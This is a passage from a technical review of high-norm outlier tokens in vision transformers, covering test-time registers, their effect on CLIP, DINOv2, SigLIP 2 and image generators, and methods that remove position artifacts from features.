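The team also used the edit to test whether a patch loses its content when it becomes an outlier. CLIP is vulnerable to typographic attacks, in which someone writes a misleading word on an object. For example, CLIP might match a photograph of an apple labeled "piano" more closely to the text "piano" than to "apple".

The test used OpenAI's CLIP and about 1,000 images from the RTA-100 dataset, each showing an object from one of 100 classes with a word written on it. For each image, text-recognition software located the largest area of writing, and the edit moved the outliers to the patches there. The team then compared the image's vector with the text vectors for the true label and the written label.

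| Treatment | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 50.5% |
| Text area replaced with its mean pixel value | 7.6% |
| Outliers moved to the text area | 7.5% |

Moving the outliers changed only about 0.02 percent of the neurons, but it worked as well as painting over the text, which masked about 10 percent of the image. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the information in an outlier's patch is lost rather than moved elsewhere in the model. CLIP could still have read the word if enough information about it had reached other tokens before the outliers formed, but at least in this test, too little had.

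Layer normalization may explain the loss, because it rescales each token before every attention block and MLP. Suppose a token has two parts, its patch content and the direction that the register neurons add, and that rescaling gives every token a length of 1. A normal token of (10, 1) becomes about (0.995, 0.100), so the next block receives mostly content. An outlier of (10, 200) becomes about (0.050, 0.999). The outlier's content is still in the residual stream at full size, but the next block receives only about a twentieth as much of it as it would from the normal token.

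As a defence, the method depends on the software finding the text, and someone with the same software could paint over the word instead. The experiment is mainly valuable because it confirms, by intervention, Darcet and colleagues' finding that outliers lose local information. In their 2023 study, outliers arose on their own, mostly on uniform patches with little content to lose. Here the researchers placed them on patches with important content, and the model largely stopped responding to that content.

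### An extra token to hold the outliers

If the edit can move outliers to any token, it can also move them out of the image. The test-time register is an extra token that Jiang and colleagues add to the input for this purpose:

1. Add a vector of zeros to the sequence of tokens and run it through the model with the rest.
2. At each register neuron, find the highest activation on the image tokens.
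3. Copy it to the extra token and set the neuron's activation on the image tokens to zero.
4. Discard the extra token at the output.

In the five-token example, the extra token would be a sixth column. It would receive the 180, and the five patches would receive nothing from these neurons, so none of them would lose its content.

In OpenCLIP, the extra token took on the high norm and the strong attention from the CLS token, and no outliers remained among the image patches. The results were nearly identical to those for moving outliers to a random patch. The attention maps became clean in both OpenCLIP and DINOv2. The attention sink remains, since the CLS token still gives much of its attention to the extra token, but a map of the image patches does not show it.

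The register also takes on the information held in outlier tokens. The team trained a linear classifier to predict the ImageNet class from a single DINOv2 token. It was right for 84.5 percent of images when given either an outlier token or the test-time register, and for 73.3 percent when given a patch from the centre of the image. The register starts as zeros and corresponds to no patch, so this information must come from other tokens through attention. Once the register neurons have lengthened the extra token, it produces queries like those of an outlier and presumably gathers the same information.

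When applied as a fixed edit, the method needs no training, but it requires a set of images for finding the neurons and access to the model's internal activations. To add a new model to the released code, users have to write functions that read and change its MLP activations and modify its input to accept extra tokens. Jiang and colleagues provide versions of OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and LLaVA with these changes already made.

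### Why one register is enough

Darcet and colleagues settled on four trained registers, though one was enough to clear their maps. To see whether several test-time registers would behave differently from one, Jiang and colleagues split the output of the last attention layer in DINOv2-L into two parts. For a token $t$,

$$\text{output}_t = \sum_{r \in R} w_{t,r}\, v_r + \sum_{s \in S} w_{t,s}\, v_s$$

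where $R$ is the set of registers, $S$ is the set of all other tokens, $w_{t,r}$ is the attention weight that token $t$ gives to token $r$, and $v_r$ is the value vector of token $r$. The first sum is everything that token $t$ receives from the registers. If adding registers doesn't change this sum, the other tokens can't benefit from them.

Registers that all start at zero and receive the same treatment would remain identical, so the team assigned each register neuron at random to one of the registers. Each register then held the activations of a different group of neurons. The team compared the first sum with its value for a single register:

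| Number of registers | Cosine similarity with one register |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 0.995 |
| 4 | 0.991 |
| 5 | 0.985 |

Even with five registers, the other tokens received almost the same update, perhaps because the register neurons share output directions. If they all write mainly to the same few entries, any group of them produces a vector that points roughly the same way. After layer normalization, the registers then have similar keys and values, so several of them act much like one.

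Trained registers are less interchangeable. The team merged the four registers of the retrained DINOv2-L into one artificial token by taking the value with the largest magnitude among the four for each entry of the vector. The update from this token had a cosine similarity of 0.834 with the original update, an angle of about 33 degrees. Trained registers therefore seem to serve mainly to hold large values, but they also do something that one token built this way cannot reproduce.

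The starting value of a test-time register matters even less than the number of registers. The team tried zeros, random values with the same mean and spread as the patch tokens, and the average of the patch tokens. ImageNet accuracy from the register was 84.5, 84.6 and 84.5 percent, respectively. Layer normalization may again be the reason. A register that starts at 10 along some content direction and receives 200 from the register neurons becomes (10, 200), while one that starts at −10 becomes (−10, 200). After rescaling, the two have a cosine similarity of 0.995, so later blocks process them almost identically.

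### Deleting the outliers damages the model

Jiang and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which sets the register neurons to zero on every token and leaves out the register. They used OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 on zero-shot ImageNet classification, in which the model matches each image with the text vectors of the class names and no new layer is trained. Zeroing ten of the model's roughly 37,000 neurons lowered accuracy from 71.3 to 55.6 percent.

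The softmax helps to explain the damage. Attention weights must sum to one, so every token has to attend to something. Suppose a token gives a score of 0 to each of three patches. The softmax turns each score $a$ into $e^a$ and divides by the total, so each patch gets a weight of one third. Now add an outlier with a score of 3.3. Since $e^{3.3}$ is about 27, the outlier gets a weight of 27/30, or 90 percent, and each patch gets about 3.3 percent.

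If the outlier's value vector is close to zero, the attention block adds only a tenth as much to the token as it would without the outlier. Deleting the outlier therefore makes the contributions of the three patches ten times as large, and the later layers receive inputs unlike any in training. OpenCLIP probably has small value vectors at its outliers, since Darcet and colleagues suggested that the model's matrix for computing values largely cancels the outlier direction.

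This also helps explain the failures of early repair in CLIP. Bai and colleagues replaced outliers with averages of their neighbours, which removed the attention sink along with the artifact. A test-time register keeps the sink but moves it.

### Replacing the outliers with a constant

In an appendix, Jiang and colleagues show that the model can do without long vectors altogether if something else has the same effect on attention. They borrowed a formula from earlier work on large activations in transformers, which adds one extra key $\mathbf{k}'$ and one extra value $\mathbf{v}'$ to each attention head:

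$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V;\mathbf{k}',\mathbf{v}') = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{Q\,[K^T \;\; \mathbf{k}']}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\begin{bmatrix} V \\ \mathbf{v}'^T \end{bmatrix}$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ contain the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and $d$ is the dimension of each key. The extra key adds one column to the matrix of attention scores, and the extra value adds one row to $V$. Every token can therefore attend to the extra key and value, which don't belong to any token and aren't part of the residual stream.

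For a single token with query $q$, let $a_i$ be its score for token $i$ and $a' = q \cdot \mathbf{k}'/\sqrt{d}$ its score for the extra key. Separating the extra term from the rest gives

$$\text{output} = (1-\alpha)\sum_i \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}\, v_i + \alpha\, \mathbf{v}', \qquad \alpha = \frac{e^{a'}}{e^{a'} + \sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

The sum is ordinary attention. The extra key and value multiply it by $1-\alpha$ and add a multiple of a constant vector. The constants are the same for every image, but $\alpha$ depends on the query, so the block's attention can still be scaled down by a different amount for each token.

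The earlier work learned $\mathbf{k}'$ and $\mathbf{v}'$ during training. Jiang and colleagues obtained them without training, in three steps:

1. Run OpenCLIP with a test-time register on 1,000 images and average the register's key and value in each attention head.
2. Remove the register and set the register neurons to zero on all tokens.
3. Insert the averaged key and value in each head as $\mathbf{k}'$ and $\mathbf{v}'$.

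| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | Zero-shot ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 71.3% |
| Register neurons set to zero | 55.6% |
| Register neurons set to zero, constants added | 71.3% |

The constants recovered the entire loss. No layer had high-norm outliers any more, and the attention maps were about as clean as those with a test-time register.

Replacing OpenCLIP's outliers with constants averaged over 1,000 images did not lower its classification accuracy. These constants contain nothing about the current image, so OpenCLIP does not need image-specific information from its outliers to classify images. For this task, its outliers matter only through their nearly constant effect on attention. Darcet and colleagues described outliers as storage for global information, but the purpose of outliers is disputed. The information in OpenCLIP's outliers may be a by-product, or other tasks may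 use it.

The evidence covers one base-size model and one classification test, and the team calls the method preliminary. Classification is a weak test of whether individual patches keep their detail. Constants might not fully replace trained registers in DINOv2, where the registers did more than hold large values.

The experiment also shows why an accuracy drop after zeroing is hard to interpret. Zeroing removes both the information in a component and its constant effect, so it can make a model seem to depend on information that it doesn't use. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026) raises this problem for trained registers and uses controls that replace the registers' content with other content instead of zeros. It also finds that registers still affect dense features, making them less dependent on the CLS token.

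Besides giving cleaner maps, removing long vectors helps engineers store a model's activations with fewer bits, which they often do to save memory. A few extreme values force them to use a coarse scale for all the others. These extremes are fairly modest in vision transformers, below about 500, but in language models they can be 10,000 times the average activation. Jiang and colleagues suggest that their substitute might also work in language models, but left this to future work.

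### A mathematical model of harmless outliers

In the NeurIPS 2025 version, Jiang and colleagues added a simple mathematical model of register neurons and high-norm tokens. According to an unofficial explainer of the paper, its first proposition is that the model can use two directions, $u_1$ for the register neuron and $u_2$ for its output, to create attention sinks without changing its prediction if both directions lie in the null space of the task head. The task head is the final layer that turns features into an answer, and its null space is the set of directions that it maps to zero.

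A small calculation illustrates the idea. Suppose the task head computes $w \cdot x$ from a token $x$, and a register neuron adds $c$ times the direction $u_2$, with $w \cdot u_2 = 0$. The prediction is then

$$w \cdot (x + c\,u_2) = w \cdot x + c\,(w \cdot u_2) = w \cdot x$$

for any value of $c$. With $w = (1, 0)$ and $u_2 = (0, 1)$, the tokens (3, 0) and (3, 200) both give 3.

The attention layers use other matrices and can still respond to $u_2$. Let $W_K$ be the matrix that computes keys. Leaving layer normalization aside, a token with query $q$ gives the lengthened token a score of

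$$\frac{q \cdot W_K x + c\,(q \cdot W_K u_2)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

If $q \cdot W_K u_2$ is positive, the score rises with $c$ until the token takes nearly all of the attention. With layer normalization, the score levels off once $u_2$ dominates the token, and the token's key then hardly changes between images. The model can thus use $u_2$ as a free direction, lengthening a token along it as much as an attention sink requires.

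The explainer connects this to the no-op hypothesis, which holds that attention heads need somewhere to direct attention when they have no useful information to add. The OpenCLIP substitution experiment fits this account well. It removed the long vectors but kept their effect on attention, and accuracy did not change, as one would expect if the task head did not use the outlier direction.

The condition on the task head also suggests why outliers can persist through training. If the loss depends only on an output that ignores $u_2$, it doesn't directly penalise long vectors in that direction. But a later task that uses the patch tokens applies a new head or compares the tokens directly, and $u_2$ may not lie in the null space of that computation. Cosine similarity, for example, has no such null space. A patch that was harmless to the original task can then look completely unlike its neighbours,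 which is how outliers disrupt methods such as LOST.

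## What test-time registers restore, from DINOv2 to image generators (2025 to 2026)

Jiang and colleagues tested the test-time register on the large DINOv2 model and on OpenCLIP. For DINOv2, they could compare three versions: the unedited model, the same model with a test-time register, and a public model trained with four registers. For OpenCLIP, they could compare only the first two, because no public OpenCLIP model has trained registers. The unedited and edited versions have the same weights, so any difference between them comes from the edit. The DINOv2 model with trained registers comes from a separate training run, so small differences in its scores may have nothing to do with registers.

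### Linear probing and zero-shot classification

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20k, mIoU | NYU depth, RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-L | 86.3 | 48.2 | 0.387 |
| DINOv2-L, trained registers | 86.7 | 49.1 | 0.382 |
| DINOv2-L, test-time register | 86.3 | 49.1 | 0.378 |
| OpenCLIP-B | 77.4 | 40.2 | 0.603 |
| OpenCLIP-B, test-time register | 77.5 | 40.3 | 0.595 |

In DINOv2, the test-time register improved segmentation by 0.9 points, as much as trained registers did, and gave the best depth score. It raised the average accuracy per class on ADE20k from 59.3 to 61.5 percent, compared with 60.8 for trained registers. OpenCLIP gained almost nothing in segmentation and slightly more in depth. The results have no error bars, so the smallest differences may be noise.

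Zero-shot classification is a stricter test for harm from the edit, because no new layer can learn to compensate for shifted features. OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy stayed at 71.3 percent for the base model and 76.4 percent for the large one, whereas zeroing the neurons had lowered accuracy. But this test uses only the whole-image vector, so it cannot show whether individual patches improved.

### Segmentation from attention maps

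The CLS token's attention in the last layer often outlines the main object in an image. Jiang and colleagues averaged this attention over all heads, turned the resulting map into a mask separating object from background, and compared it with hand-made masks for 4,276 ImageNet images. They also computed mean average precision (mAP), which measures how well the attention values rank object pixels above background pixels and needs no cutoff.

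| Measure | DINOv2-L | DINOv2-L, trained registers | DINOv2-L, test-time register | OpenCLIP | OpenCLIP, test-time register |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean IoU | 38.3 | 33.9 | 38.9 | 34.7 | 40.0 |
| Pixel accuracy | 87.6 | 91.4 | 87.6 | 76.0 | 74.2 |
| mAP | 80.6 | 79.0 | 81.1 | 79.2 | 82.1 |

OpenCLIP's mean IoU rose by 5.3 points while its pixel accuracy fell by 1.8. This can happen when a mask covers more of the object but also more of the background. Suppose an image has 100 patches, 30 of which show the object. A mask that covers 12 object patches and 6 background patches gets 24 patches wrong, so its accuracy is 76 percent and its IoU for the object is 12/36, or 33 percent. A mask that covers 20 object patches and 16 background patches gets 26 wrong, so its accuracy is lower, at 74 percent, but its IoU is higher, at 20/46, or 43 percent.

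The IoU scores above apparently measure only the object, as in this example. If they included the background in the average, a model with 87.6 percent pixel accuracy could not score below 43.8.

OpenCLIP's mAP also rises, which confirms that its attention maps improved and that the IoU gain doesn't depend on the choice of cutoff. DINOv2's gains are about half a point. Jiang and colleagues suspect that OpenCLIP gained more because its attention maps had more artifacts. The DINOv2 model with trained registers has the highest pixel accuracy but the lowest IoU and mAP, possibly because its masks are smaller. The DINOv2 results therefore don't establish which kind of register gives better maps.

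### Object discovery with DINOv2

The largest gain came in object discovery with LOST, the method by Siméoni and colleagues that grows a box from the patch with the fewest links to other patches. Jiang and colleagues tried the keys, queries and values of the last four layers and reported the best score for each model. They also added a constant to all the dot products between patches, a step that Darcet and colleagues had suggested. The scores are CorLoc:

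| Dataset | DINOv2-L | DINOv2-L, trained registers | DINOv2-L, test-time register | OpenCLIP | OpenCLIP, test-time register |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC 2007 | 32.2 | 56.2 | 53.8 | 30.8 | 30.9 |
| VOC 2012 | 36.8 | 60.2 | 57.9 | 35.9 | 35.9 |
| COCO20k | 25.4 | 42.3 | 41.9 | 23.4 | 23.6 |

In DINOv2, the test-time register closed 90 percent of the gap to trained registers on both VOC datasets and 98 percent on COCO20k. In the 2023 comparison, the model retrained with registers differed from the original in every weight, so its better LOST score could have had other causes. The test-time register leaves the weights unchanged and moves only the activations of 45 neurons, so the outliers themselves must account for most of the original model's poor score.

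The intermediate steps of LOST show how this happens. Without the test-time register, the map of how many links each patch has is noisy, and the seed can land outside the object. With it, the map looks much like that of the model with trained registers. The gain depends on the discovery method. With TokenCut, Lin and colleagues measured 46.4 on VOC 2007 for DINOv2-L without registers, which leaves less to recover.

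### OpenCLIP's unexplained scores

OpenCLIP gained at most 0.2 points. Jiang and colleagues attribute the small gain to the model's value vectors, in which outliers hardly show. The register sharpened the LOST maps that use keys and queries, but the table reports only the best feature type for each model. If values were already the best, the table would not show improvements in keys and queries.

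This may explain why the score did not rise, but not why it was so low. If OpenCLIP's maps were already fairly clean, as the team says, its score should have been well above that of the unedited DINOv2, but it was lower on all three datasets. Darcet and colleagues had also obtained 38.8 on VOC 2007 with their own OpenCLIP model.

A second reason for doubt is that the three baseline scores, 30.8, 35.9 and 23.4, match to the decimal those for the raw base-size DINOv2 in the DVT experiments. Those experiments tested a different model and used vector lengths instead of keys, queries or values, so all three scores are very unlikely to match by chance.

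The scores may match because LOST drew its box around the whole image. It does this when the added constant is large enough to make all dot products positive, because it then keeps every patch. CorLoc becomes the share of images in which one object's box fills at least half of the frame, which is the same for every model. A search for the best setting could settle on such a constant whenever no other setting does better. A copying error would also explain the match. Neither team mentions the match, and no published test distinguishes between the explanations, although scoring a whole-image box on the three datasets would be easy.

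Until someone does so, the OpenCLIP scores are poor evidence of how registers affect that model. The DINOv2 result does not depend on those scores, but if the default box is the right explanation, the unedited DINOv2-L scored only one or two points higher than a box chosen without using the image.

### What the register token holds

Jiang and colleagues extended their single-token classification test to the CLS token and a trained register, and to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small images in 10 and 100 classes. The figures are accuracy percentages for DINOv2-L:

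| Dataset | CLS token | Patch at the centre | Outlier | Trained register | Test-time register |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 85.6 | 73.3 | 84.5 | 83.1 | 84.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4 | 98.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.4 | 88.1 | 92.8 | 93.0 | 93.0 |

The test-time register is within 0.2 points of the outliers on all three datasets and 1.4 points better than the trained register on ImageNet.

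Comparing the test-time register only with a single central patch exaggerates its advantage. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the ImageNet test and added the average of all patch tokens. The average scored 84.4 percent, compared with 84.5 for the test-time register and 83.1 for a trained one. The register does hold information about the whole image, but averaging the patches works nearly as well for naming the main object, so the probe doesn't show that the register stores anything missing elsewhere.

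### A vision-language model

LLaVA-Llama-3-8B answers questions about images. Its CLIP image encoder produces patch tokens, a small network converts them into a form the language model can use, and the language model processes them along with the question. Jiang and colleagues added a test-time register to the encoder and discarded it before the patch tokens reached the language model.

The average over eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2, and individual scores changed by −0.5 to +0.8 points. The largest rise was on HallusionBench, which tests for false statements about images. The largest falls were on AI2D, which tests diagram understanding, and MMBench, a general test. This is what one would expect if the language model had already adapted to the outliers, which were present during its training.

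The attention maps changed more. Jiang and colleagues averaged the language model's attention from the answer token to the image tokens over all layers and heads. Without the register, much of this attention went to a few outliers in empty parts of the picture. Adding the register produced maps that showed which objects the model had attended to, even when they were the wrong ones. In one example, the question asked about the man closest to the camera, and the map showed that the model had located the wrong person. In another, the map showed attention on a parking space marked "32", which the team says looks like "28" upside down.

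Such maps could help engineers diagnose mistakes, but the evidence consists of selected examples. The team did not measure how often the cleaner maps highlight the region that determines the answer. Attention is also a rough guide to what a model uses, because a token can receive a lot of attention and contribute little.

### Two groups of outliers in SigLIP 2

In May 2026, a team from Rice University and Apple took the method to a new model family and a new task. Their paper, *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers*, concerns image generators that work in three stages:

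1. A frozen vision transformer turns each training image into patch tokens.
2. A diffusion transformer learns to produce tokens like these by removing noise step by step, starting from pure noise.
3. A decoder turns the generated tokens into pixels.

The generator has to reproduce any outliers from the first stage. The team found severe outliers in the last few layers of SigLIP 2's base-size model, strongest in the second-to-last layer and somewhat weaker in the output.

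A larger version, SigLIP2-So400, needed more than one round of repair. The team measured the lengths of its output tokens on 10,000 ImageNet images and found two separate groups of outliers. A single search for register neurons removed only the more extreme group. The team therefore proceeded as follows:

1. Find the register neurons in the unedited model and move their activations to an extra token.
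2. With this edit in place, measure the token lengths again.
3. If a group of overlong tokens remains, repeat the search to find the neurons behind it.
4. Edit all the neurons found in both searches together.

After the second round, both groups were gone. A single search probably misses the second group because it ranks neurons by their activation on outliers, and the most extreme outliers can dominate that ranking. OpenCLIP and DINOv2-L needed only one set of neurons, but this result suggests that other models may need more.

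### Training an image generator on the cleaned tokens

The team trained the same generator on tokens from edited and unedited encoders, for 80 passes through ImageNet. The main score is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a classifier's features for generated and real images; lower is better. The inception score is higher when the classifier labels individual images confidently and the images cover many classes. Precision estimates the share of generated images that look like real ones, and recall estimates how much of the variety of real images the generator covers.

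| Encoder | FID | Inception score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2-B | 5.89 | 156.5 | 0.686 | 0.562 |
| SigLIP2-B, test-time register | 4.63 | 177.2 | 0.748 | 0.542 |
| SigLIP2-So400 | 7.04 | 167.0 | 0.682 | 0.515 |
| SigLIP2-So400, one round | 6.66 | 166.9 | 0.687 | 0.527 |
| SigLIP2-So400, two rounds | 6.48 | 163.4 | 0.684 | 0.531 |

With the base encoder, FID fell by 21 percent, and the images became more realistic but slightly less varied. With the larger encoder, FID fell by 8 percent over both rounds, but the inception score also dropped slightly.

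The second round lowered FID by only 0.18, and its benefit for image quality is uncertain because two results in the same paper, for what appears to be the same generator trained on the base-size DINOv2 with registers, differ by 0.16 (3.95 and 4.11). The histogram of token lengths is much clearer evidence that the second round removed outliers than the FID is that removing them improved image quality. The same caution applies to the team's comparison of the DINOv2 encoder with trained registers (FID 3.95) and without them (4.16). Darcet and colleagues had also found no high-norm outliers in DINOv2 at that size.

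Repairing the encoder requires no training, but the generator must be trained on the cleaned tokens, so an existing generator would need retraining. The decoder can stay as it is, because retraining it for the edited encoder did not improve the generated images. This suggests that the edit changes most tokens only slightly.

The diffusion transformer also develops outliers, mainly in its middle layers. Adding 36 trained registers there lowered FID from 5.89 to 5.33. The test-time register alone lowered it to 4.63, and using both lowered it to 4.58. At this length of training, nearly all of the improvement therefore came from the test-time register, which requires no training. With ten times as much training, using both lowered FID from 3.85 to 3.26, so the benefit shrinks as the generator improves but does not disappear.

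### Ignoring the outliers during training

A simpler remedy would be to leave the encoder alone and tell the generator to ignore the outliers. The team tested this by masking them in the training loss:

$$L = \frac{\sum_i m_i\,\lVert \hat v_i - v_i \rVert_2^2}{\sum_i m_i}, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \lVert z_i \rVert_2 \le 100 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $z_i$ is the encoder's token for patch $i$, $v_i$ is the target that the generator should predict for it, and $\hat v_i$ is its prediction. The loss excludes tokens whose norm exceeds 100. This mask removed 0.1 percent of tokens, and FID got slightly worse, rising from 5.89 to 6.06.

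The team concludes that the problem is the loss of local information, not a few huge errors dominating training, because masking those errors didn't help. An outlier no longer describes its patch, and ignoring it doesn't restore that information.

The experiment is consistent with this conclusion but does not rule out other explanations. Masking changes only the loss, so the outliers still enter the generator as input and can disturb other tokens through attention. Masking also trains the generator less at the affected positions, though it must produce a token at every position during generation. Other encoder tokens have already absorbed content from the outliers, as in CLIP, which masking does not correct. A test-time register avoids all three problems because it acts inside the encoder, before the outliers affect other tokens.

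### Using the register as a guide for generation

In July 2026, Hong and colleagues used the register itself, which other applications discard. Their generator represents an image with only 32 tokens and needs no training of its own. It starts from the tokens of an existing image and adjusts them until the decoded picture matches a text prompt, as measured by CLIP. A good summary of the whole scene might help when there are so few tokens.

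The team's method, RegToken, takes a register vector from a frozen DINOv2 or OpenCLIP and finds the most similar entry, $\tilde r$, in the fixed list of vectors that the decoder accepts. It then mixes this entry into the first token:

$$z_0 \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,z_0 + \gamma\,\tilde r$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength. The optimisation afterwards changes only this token.

RegToken also finds the register neurons differently. For each weight matrix $W$ in the model, it compares the response to a real input $z$ with the response to a random vector $\tilde z$ of the same length:

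$$\mathrm{NFN} = \frac{\lVert W z \rVert_2}{\lVert W \tilde z \rVert_2}$$

A high ratio means that the matrix stretches real inputs unusually strongly, as expected where outliers form. The method searches near the few layers with the highest ratios and sets the outlier cutoff for each image from the median and spread of its token norms. In DINOv2, the gap in norm between the register and the patches was 485 with eight neurons chosen this way, compared with 469 with 50 neurons chosen by the original method. In OpenCLIP, the two methods produced about the same gap.

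The next table gives results with DINOv2. Its FID scores come from 5,000 images and a different generator, so they are not comparable with the SigLIP 2 figures.

| Vector mixed into the first token | FID | Inception score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2 | 281 |
| Random | 22.5 | 278 |
| CLS token | 20.5 | 281 |
| Test-time register, original method | 21.5 | 283 |
| Trained register | 20.4 | 285 |
| RegToken | 20.1 | 289 |

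The original test-time register made FID slightly worse than adding nothing. FID improved only after the team changed how it selects and constructs the register, and with those changes RegToken was only 0.4 better than the ordinary CLS token.

That margin is smaller than an unexplained difference in the team's own data. When nothing is mixed in, neither DINOv2 nor OpenCLIP affects the result, so the two figures should match, but the supplement lists 21.2 for one and 21.7 for the other. RegToken beat the CLS token with both models and with several other versions of the generator, so the advantage may be real, but its size is doubtful.

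The register's source also matters. In the main test, it came from the same image as the starting tokens. With a register from another image of the same class, FID was 20.6, and with one from a random image it was 21.1, almost the same as with no register. Much of the benefit therefore depends on information about the particular image or its class. Hong and colleagues describe the same-image setting as a diagnostic test rather than ordinary generation from text.

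They also argue that registers mainly hold smooth, scene-level information such as lighting and layout. Their evidence is a Fourier analysis along the entries of the feature vector, where registers had more low-frequency energy than other tokens. These are not image frequencies, and the link to the image is a correlation with the low-frequency content of the pixels, which the team calls moderate. The method's failures are at least consistent with the idea, since RegToken helps least when the picture depends on fine texture or exact geometry.

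### Long vectors that arise in the language model

A vision-language model may still have image tokens with abnormally large norms after its image encoder is cleaned. In *Mind the Spike*, Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) studied massive activations that arise inside the language model, in which a few fixed entries of a token's vector take values thousands of times larger than is typical. They examined 25 models on 300 images each and excluded tokens that were already massive when they entered the language model. The activations they studied are therefore separate from the outliers that a test-time register removes from an encoder, and they did not test that method.

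Ten of the 25 models formed massive activations on image tokens, in 1.7 to 100 percent of images depending on the model. In each of the ten, a single MLP block produced these activations, and it was usually much deeper in the network than the block that produces them for text. The block responds to one direction in its input, called the trigger direction. The team computed this direction from the block's weights, using one measurement to determine its sign.

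The affected tokens tended to have the least in common with the rest of the image. Their location was also unstable. Across six ordinary corruptions, such as noise or a change in brightness, a massive activation appeared in 3,152 cases and disappeared in 476. In nine of the ten models, an attacker with access to the weights could create or remove a massive activation by changing each pixel value by at most 1/255, and the models' yes-or-no answers stayed the same in 93 to 100 percent of attempts.

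To prevent the activations, the team removed the trigger direction from what the block receives. If $t$ is the trigger direction with length 1 and $x$ is an image token, the MLP receives

$$x' = x - (t \cdot x)\,t$$

while the residual stream keeps the original $x$. On a set of yes-or-no questions about unaltered images, this eliminated massive activations in six models and reduced them by 45 to 81 percent in the other four. In eight models the outputs hardly changed, with 1,599 of 1,600 answers the same. In Molmo2-8B and Pixtral-12B, which form massive activations on every image, only 53 and 13 percent of the captions kept the same wording, although the quality scores did not fall noticeably.

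In OpenCLIP, by contrast, deleting the outliers without a substitute greatly reduced accuracy. The results may differ because a language model has another attention sink. Before an image token develops a massive activation, it typically gives more than half of its attention to a text token near the start of the input, and the edit does not change that text token. Ngnawé and colleagues leave open whether the massive activations on image tokens serve any purpose.

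### Where the method stops working

The original method requires the user to choose three settings for each model. Hong and colleagues replaced the fixed threshold with one computed from the data, but their version still needs settings for the number of layers, outliers and neurons. In SigLIP2-So400, a successful first search still left a whole group of outliers, so a user has to check the token lengths both before and after the edit.

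Jiang and colleagues worked mainly with one OpenCLIP model and one DINOv2 model, and left less common vision transformers to future work. Later evidence covers another family, SigLIP 2, but those models are trained on images and captions, like CLIP. DINOv2-L is still the only model whose dense-feature benchmarks include a retrained model for comparison.

The edit also acts only on MLP neurons, although other components may contribute to outliers. It does not remove position artifacts, because these patterns run through all patches and do not depend on a few neurons with extreme activations. A test-time register therefore has little to remove in the base-size DINOv2, where position artifacts are the main fault.

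## Removing or shrinking position directions in the features (2025 to 2026)

Another group of methods targets position artifacts, which test-time registers leave in place. These methods edit the features after the model has computed them. They assume that position enters every patch token along the same few directions, and they delete or shrink those directions.

Suppose that a feature has two numbers. The first grows steadily from left to right in every image, and the second depends on the content. Position then lies along the direction (1, 0), and setting the first number to zero for every patch removes it. In a real model the direction is rarely a single entry of the vector. If $u$ is a vector of length 1 along it, the cleaned version of a token $z$ is

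$$z' = z - (z \cdot u)\,u$$

This subtracts the token's projection onto $u$. DVT learns a separate vector for every cell of the grid, while a projection needs only the direction and works on a grid of any size. But the subtraction also deletes any content that lies along $u$. The methods differ mainly in how they find the directions and whether they delete them entirely.

### Finding the directions with a position predictor

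Venkataramanan, Pariza and colleagues (2025) introduced the earliest of these methods, Removal of Absolute Spatial Attributes (RASA), in *Franca*. Franca is an openly released family of vision models that follows the DINOv2 recipe. The team had grouped patches from COCO photographs into about 65,000 clusters of similar features and found that many of DINOv2's clusters contained patches from the same spot on the grid, regardless of what the patches showed.

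RASA works in rounds:

1. Train two linear predictors on the patch tokens, one for the row and one for the column. For token $Z_i$, the prediction is $\sigma(WZ_i)$, where $W$ has two rows and the sigmoid $\sigma$ keeps the output between 0 and 1. The loss is the mean squared distance to the true coordinates.
2. Turn the two rows of $W$ into perpendicular vectors of length 1, $u_r$ and $u_c$. They define a plane.
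3. Subtract each token's projection onto that plane:

$$Z_i' = Z_i - (Z_i \cdot u_r)\,u_r - (Z_i \cdot u_c)\,u_c$$

4. Train new predictors on the cleaned tokens, and continue until they stop improving.

This usually takes no more than nine rounds, and the team used eight for Franca. Eight rounds remove at most 16 of the 768 directions in a base-size model. Each round is a multiplication by a fixed matrix, so the team could multiply all the matrices together and fold the result into the weights of the last layer without adding any computation to the finished model.

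The predictors need no labels, because the position of every patch is known. The team trained them on the 17,125 images of Pascal VOC, with five passes in each round. About 10,000 images were enough, and it made no difference whether they showed whole scenes or single objects. RASA still requires light training, because it fits the predictors by gradient descent across many images.

RASA improves segmentation only slightly in the reported tests. Venkataramanan and colleagues tested segmentation without training a layer, by labelling each patch from the 30 most similar patches in a set of labelled images. For the base-size Franca, RASA raised the score from 76.2 to 76.7 mIoU on VOC and from 35.0 to 35.3 on ADE20k. After only two rounds of RASA, the scores were 76.2 and 34.5, no better than the untreated model's. With linear probing, RASA left the scores unchanged at 89.4 and 46.0. RASA helps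 more with object discovery, where Lin and colleagues found that it improved all six DINOv2 and DINOv3 models they tested.

One reason for the modest effect may be that the direction that best predicts position can differ from the direction along which the pattern lies. Suppose that a token's two entries are $10x + c$ and $c$, where $x$ is the column and $c$ is content. The ramp lies entirely in the first entry, but the best predictor uses the direction $(1, -1)$, because subtracting the second entry from the first cancels the content and leaves $10x$. Projecting that direction out leaves $5x + c$ in both entries, so half the ramp survives in each, and position and content are harder to separate than before. A vector with hundreds of entries leaves later rounds more directions to remove, but the mismatch can remain.

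A predictor of rows and columns can also miss symmetrical patterns. For example, a bump in the middle of the grid has the same value on the left as on the right, so on its own it doesn't help predict the column.

### Ramps in many models

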